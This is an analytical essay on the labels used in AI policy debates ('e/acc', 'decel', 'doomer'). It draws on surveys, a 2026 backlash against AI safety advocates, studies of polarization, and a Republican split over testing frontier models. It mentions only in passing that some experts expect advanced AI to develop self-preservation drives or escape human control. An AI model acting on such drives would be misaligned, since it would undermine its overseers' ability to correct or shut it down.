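Verdon, Andreessen and Tan chose the label e/acc for themselves, and Buterin chose a variation on it. The table lists only what others call Sacks, Huang and LeCun, which isn't evidence that they would accept the label. Dashes mark unfilled cells.

| | Label they use | Label others give them | Stated policy on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guillaume Verdon** | e/acc | Leader of a movement that Techdirt calls authoritarian | No regulation for now; open-source models; a right to own computing power |
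| **Marc Andreessen** | Techno-optimist, accelerationist, e/acc | Leader of the Republican accelerationists, according to experts in Mitchell | Leave AI to markets and don't slow it down |
| **Garry Tan** | e/acc, centrist, moderate Democrat | Accelerationist (eNCA) | Opposes safety rules whose costs small companies can't absorb |
| **David Sacks** | — | Accelerationist (Goldman, Bannon, eNCA) | Rapid deployment and minimal regulation |
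| **Jensen Huang** | — | Member of the "go-faster camp" (eNCA) | — |
| **Yann LeCun** | — | Holder of "broadly accelerationist views" (Vox) | — |
| **Vitalik Buterin** | d/acc, techno-optimist | — | Defensive technology first; legal liability; a possible global "soft pause" |

The evidence for calling Huang and LeCun accelerationists is thin. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, and AFP mentions the chips but quotes nothing he has said about policy. LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has for years dismissed warnings of existential danger as overblown, but a person could share his view of that risk and still want strict rules on privacy or fraud.

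### "Doomer" and "decel"

E/acc's supporters have names for their opponents. A "decel", short for decelerationist, is someone they consider passive and overly cautious about the future. The New Atlantis suggests that decels include comfortable employees of large tech companies who chase promotions when they could be making history. Supporters call people who think AI may well destroy humanity "doomers". Verdon has said that the culture war used to be between left and right, but that now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death".

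"Decel" describes a temperament and doesn't specify what its target wants to slow down or by how much. Someone who wants outside auditors to test new models can get the same name as someone who wants all AI research to stop. E/acc's founders have sometimes written more carefully than terms like this suggest. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and called it valuable "reliability engineering". In the same post he said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

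"Doomer" has since entered ordinary news reporting. A 2025 report on New Hampshire Public Radio's site put the word in quotation marks, but AFP's guide uses it as a heading without them. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reproduces the start of an MIT Technology Review feature that uses the word throughout but acknowledges that many of the people called doomers would rather be known as advocates for AI safety.

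The word also covers very different degrees of pessimism. Vox reserves it for people who think extinction is all but certain without radical constraints. Obsolete applies it to anyone who believes AI could become capable enough to be very bad for humanity. AFP's usage includes Amodei, who doesn't meet Vox's definition because he thinks careful work by companies and governments can avert the danger and is building the technology himself.

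This looseness affects policy arguments. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, Sacks said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Krishnan said that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Obsolete interviewed, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Whether such systems will arrive soon is a separate question from whether they'll be dangerous. Using one name for people who answer yes to either question makes it easy to treat a missed date as proof that the danger was imaginary.

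### The September 2026 campaign

On 8 September 2026 an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation in a series of tweets warning about AI, which drew more than 173 million views. Weeks of serious press coverage of AI risk followed, along with a wave of attacks on people who warn about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to measure those attacks.

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies on safety, so the attacks were partly aimed at people like him. He concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI and that they deserve scepticism too, but he complains that their accusers are also running a well-funded messaging campaign.

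Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts pushing the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine types. Posts of one type called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts of other types tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR (an organisation that tests AI models), or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. He found that every type had circulated before Coxon's resignation and spiked right after it. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm, or to political groups that the AI industry funds. But some prolific posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

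The government also rejected effective altruism. Mathur reports that on 16 September an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised over the Pentagon and the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country." Johnston says the White House shared a Pentagon account's message, possibly the same post, that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

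Johnston makes a good case that people with money and power at stake amplified the attacks, but his tweet counts are weaker evidence that anyone coordinated them. He chose the accounts because they were making the attacks, so we can't tell from his sample what share of all criticism came from the industry. The spike doesn't prove coordination either, since a resignation that millions of people saw would set off a burst of angry posts without any.

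## Does the label help anyone judge an argument about AI policy?

Suppose an investor argues that mandatory testing of AI models would crush small firms, and an opponent replies that the investor is an accelerationist with money in AI companies. The reply is an ad hominem argument, one that responds to an argument by pointing to the person making it. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*, part of an introductory logic course, describes both fallacious and legitimate uses of such arguments. Whether this one is legitimate depends on how the investor supported the claim.

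### The investor and the testing rule

Suppose the investor says that a test costs $2 million and that the rule covers every company that releases a model (all figures here are invented). A startup that has raised $5 million would have to spend 40 per cent of its money on one test, so the investor is probably right that many startups would fold. If the rule covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the same test would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of training, and the investor would be wrong. The answer depends on the price of the test and the wording of the rule, which other people can check and which the investor's shares don't affect.

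The shares matter more if the investor gives no figures and just says that, after twenty years of backing startups, he knows they couldn't survive the rule. Listeners then have only his judgment, and it's reasonable to trust it less if the rule would cost him money. But discounting his word gives them no reason to think small firms would be fine. Even when he offers figures, his financial interest is a reason to look for facts he may have left out, such as an exemption for small companies.

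Of the opponent's two accusations, the one about holdings is more useful. Calling the investor an "accelerationist" mostly repeats that he dislikes rules of this kind, which was already clear from his argument. Holdings aren't a perfect guide either. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their strongest models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the arrangement while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it, though all of them had a great deal of money in AI.

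The label can help predict what someone will do. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly indicated at a briefing that he wouldn't oppose the order. He then called Trump to object, and Trump postponed the signing indefinitely. Someone who thought of Sacks as an accelerationist would have been less surprised by the call than someone who took him at his word, although his record of opposing AI rules supported the same prediction. His objections still need an answer. According to Kahn, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. The second fear was plausible, since dozens of Trump's own allies asked for compulsory testing that same week.

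In experiments, people don't seem to distinguish these cases very well. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed scientific claims to 439 college students and then to 199 adults, pairing each claim with an attack on its evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist seemed to do about as much damage as attacks on the evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive, which helped people keep their misconception.

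Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three other experiments, in which people followed their party's endorsement of a policy less when they learned that lobbyists and donors were behind it. That reaction is easier to defend, because an endorsement without an argument is only testimony, and it makes sense to ask who paid for it.

### Capture and descent

Some critics say that doomers are a front for regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list several ways AI companies can gain from talk of extinction. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It can also lead to burdensome rules that keep competitors out, and distract regulators from copyright and surveillance. They add that well-meaning academics may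 serve these interests unintentionally.

These gains are a good reason not to take an AI executive's word that extinction is likely, or that safety requires a particular licensing scheme. They have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. Calling the warnings a "front" also implies that the people giving them don't mean them, and a company's gain is poor evidence of that when the speaker doesn't work for an AI company. The most useful part of the charge is its prediction that safety rules would burden newcomers more than established firms, which is also the investor's claim and needs the same evidence.

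E/acc's descent from Land doesn't by itself show that e/acc is anti-democratic. Andreessen reversed Land's conclusion about who benefits from technocapital, so he could have dropped Land's politics too. The idea of technocapital appears in Land's *Meltdown*, 18 years before the essay that named the Dark Enlightenment.

Critics can reply that Andreessen chose to cite Land, more than a decade after that essay, and that *Meltdown* already treated governments and public opinion as obstacles. This justifies asking Andreessen what he thinks of democracy, but it doesn't establish his view. A better test is which decisions his proposals would take away from voters. Techdirt's complaint that he wants markets to replace democratic control is an argument of this kind, and its strength doesn't depend on any connection to Land.

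AI safety researchers face the same sort of attack. Some critics who use the term TESCREAL trace worries about extinction back to eugenics. Bristow and colleagues respond that good and bad ideas can be mixed together, and that a field with objectionable origins may develop in valuable directions. They also point out that the critics themselves are unsure how far AI developers endorse the TESCREAL ideologies. Anyone who accepts this defence of AI safety has to accept it for e/acc too.

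### Three separate questions

People might infer from the label "accelerationist" how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, how fast they want AI built, and who they think should control it. The label is informative about speed, because that's what the word means, but it's a much worse guide to the other two. Land and Andreessen both oppose slowing AI down, yet they expect opposite outcomes for humans. On control, Land favors authoritarian city-states, while Verdon favors a right to own computing power. "Doomer", by contrast, indicates that someone takes the danger seriously but not how fast they want AI built, as Amodei's case illustrates.

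The labels could still be useful if these views usually went together and Land were an exception. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) has some of the most direct evidence on this. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. They also chose when they would like AGI to be built. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

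Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and tended to want AGI soon. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and wanted more caution. Average agreement with the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly was 3.4 out of 5 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who would never build it. The picture of two camps therefore has some truth to it, since how soon an expert wants AGI is a clue to how dangerous they think it is.

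It's only a clue, though. Field counts two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). The link between preferred speed and views of risk is among the stronger ones, but many people are still exceptions to it. In the survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and these people fit neither camp well.

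Only 17 per cent of respondents thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and industry respondents rejected the idea at least as firmly as safety researchers did. Safety researchers were also the most inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57 on that statement against 2.29 for people in industry. It is hard to guess from a word like "decel" that the most worried group in this sample had the highest expectations of current technology.

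The survey is small, and about nine in ten of the people contacted didn't answer. Those who did may have been unusually interested in safety, and only about ten worked in safety. Field didn't ask who should control AI, so the survey can't help with that question. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, ranging from a warning by Stuart Russell to a news story that left out existential risk, and their opinions barely changed whichever one they read. Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews, but it may only show that five minutes of reading isn't enough to change an expert's mind.

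### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons people give. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by other speakers and looked for root disagreements, ones that wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other point.

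Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40.1 per cent were about causes, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and only 11.1 per cent about values. One pair was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Calling one an accelerationist and the other a doomer doesn't identify either disagreement.

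Some of these results fit a two-camp picture. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the optimist-pessimist pairs reached conclusions that directly contradicted each other, and only 16 of the 209 conclusions were neutral. But the share of pairs in direct contradiction was 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on AI's effects on human relationships, where values mattered more. Koçak and colleagues also sorted conclusions into optimistic and pessimistic before comparing them, so their method was bound to produce two sides. They compared arguments within each topic, so their results don't show whether optimists about extinction are also optimists about jobs.

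Podcast guests often don't state their values, and the models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value judgments. Values probably play a larger part in arguments with e/acc's founders than these averages suggest. Verdon looks forward to non-biological successors, so he and a typical safety researcher may disagree about which outcomes count as catastrophes.

### Sorting people into camps

Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts and causes could turn into conflicts of identity. Bristow and colleagues have a similar worry about ideological sorting, in which opinions on separate questions become grouped into a few opposing camps. Strong sorting makes it easier to stereotype people and harder for mixed positions to be heard. When sorting is weak, each side includes people who agree with the other side about something. Bristow and colleagues call these people "surprising validators"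 and think they help the groups understand each other.

They were writing about a different division, between an "ethics" camp that worries mainly about harms such as discrimination and a "safety" camp that worries mainly about losing control of AI. They argue that the two camps support many of the same policies, and they list e/acc and d/acc among the groups that this division leaves out. Their argument applies fairly well to accelerationists and doomers too. But it relies on research about other conflicts, and they didn't measure whether names for AI camps make sorting worse.

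The evidence about older political labels is better. Mason (2018), in *Ideologues without Issues*, used an August 2016 survey of 2,500 Americans to compare the effects of identity and opinion. She measured identity with questions such as how often people say "we" when they talk about liberals or conservatives. She also recorded their positions on six issues and asked whether they would marry someone from each group. Preference for marrying within the group rose 30 points on a 100-point scale from the weakest identity to the strongest, but only 12 points from the least consistent set of opinions to the most consistent. In a second national survey, self-described conservatives were on average left of centre across the six issues.

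Mason's results suggest that people can be hostile to a rival label without disagreeing much about policy. But the results come from surveys, so they can't show that identity caused the hostility, and political scientists still disagree about whether it does. *The Nature of Affective Polarization* (2021) concludes that party identity is the main reason Democrats and Republicans dislike each other, and that policies matter largely as signs of loyalty. Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023), in *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?*, find little convincing evidence that people care about party identity apart from policy. Identity and policy are hard to separate because people can guess a stranger's policy views from their party. They are even harder to separate with "accelerationist", since the word itself refers to a policy.

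No study yet isolates the effect of calling somebody an accelerationist. In a randomised trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to finish in November 2026, participants reflect on different parts of their identity before dividing $100 among four organisations. The trial doesn't vary the labels for camps in the AI debate.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied AI bills in three states for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, but they didn't run an experiment on party cues either. They found that early AI bills could win support from both parties partly because neither party had an established position for its members to follow. Agreement became harder as lobbyists got better organised, legislators proposed stronger rules, and AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over. They don't list names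 for AI camps among the causes, though only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted took part in the survey.

### The Republican split

"Accelerationist" has been used most prominently to mark a division within one party. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, quotes Mitchell telling Bannon that the three other coalitions competing for Trump's attention were "united against the tech accelerationists". These coalitions agree more on whom they oppose than on what policies they want. The pro-family group, for example, worries about chatbot-related suicide and deepfake pornography, which have little to do with Chinese influence. Competition with China is even one of Sacks's main reasons for opposing regulation.

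Four months later, some of these opponents agreed on a policy. Axios' *Scoop* reports that more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and the conservative activist Amy Kremer, signed a letter to ask for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter, which compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation. The signatories asked for much more than the voluntary order that Trump shelved the same week.

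The label may have helped this coalition form by giving people with different complaints one name for their opponents, but the coalition probably didn't need it. The passages Axios quotes attack "unelected elites" and don't mention accelerationists. The signatories also had a more obvious reason to act, since Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and the letter warned about AI breaking into critical infrastructure.

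Republicans who ask for regulation are good examples of surprising validators. So the label may have deepened a division among Republicans while making AI policy less of a contest between the parties. The signatories may not be unusual among Republican voters, 79 per cent of whom supported government testing before release in a poll that Kahn cites, although the Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns on AI risk. But the parties are moving apart in other ways. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats now have a far lower opinion of them.

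The best argument for a label like "accelerationist" is that it helps readers see a faction's influence. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all called Trump about the testing order, and without a name for what they had in common, a reader might take the calls for three independent opinions. Political reporting needs some group names, but the details in Kahn's article about who called, what they wanted and which companies they run are more informative than the label.

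A group name can also make people look more united than they are. Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. It found a broad range of attitudes to technology, which moved further apart after ChatGPT's launch. "Accelerationist" describes Musk's lobbying in May 2026 well enough, but three years earlier he signed a letter asking AI labs to pause.
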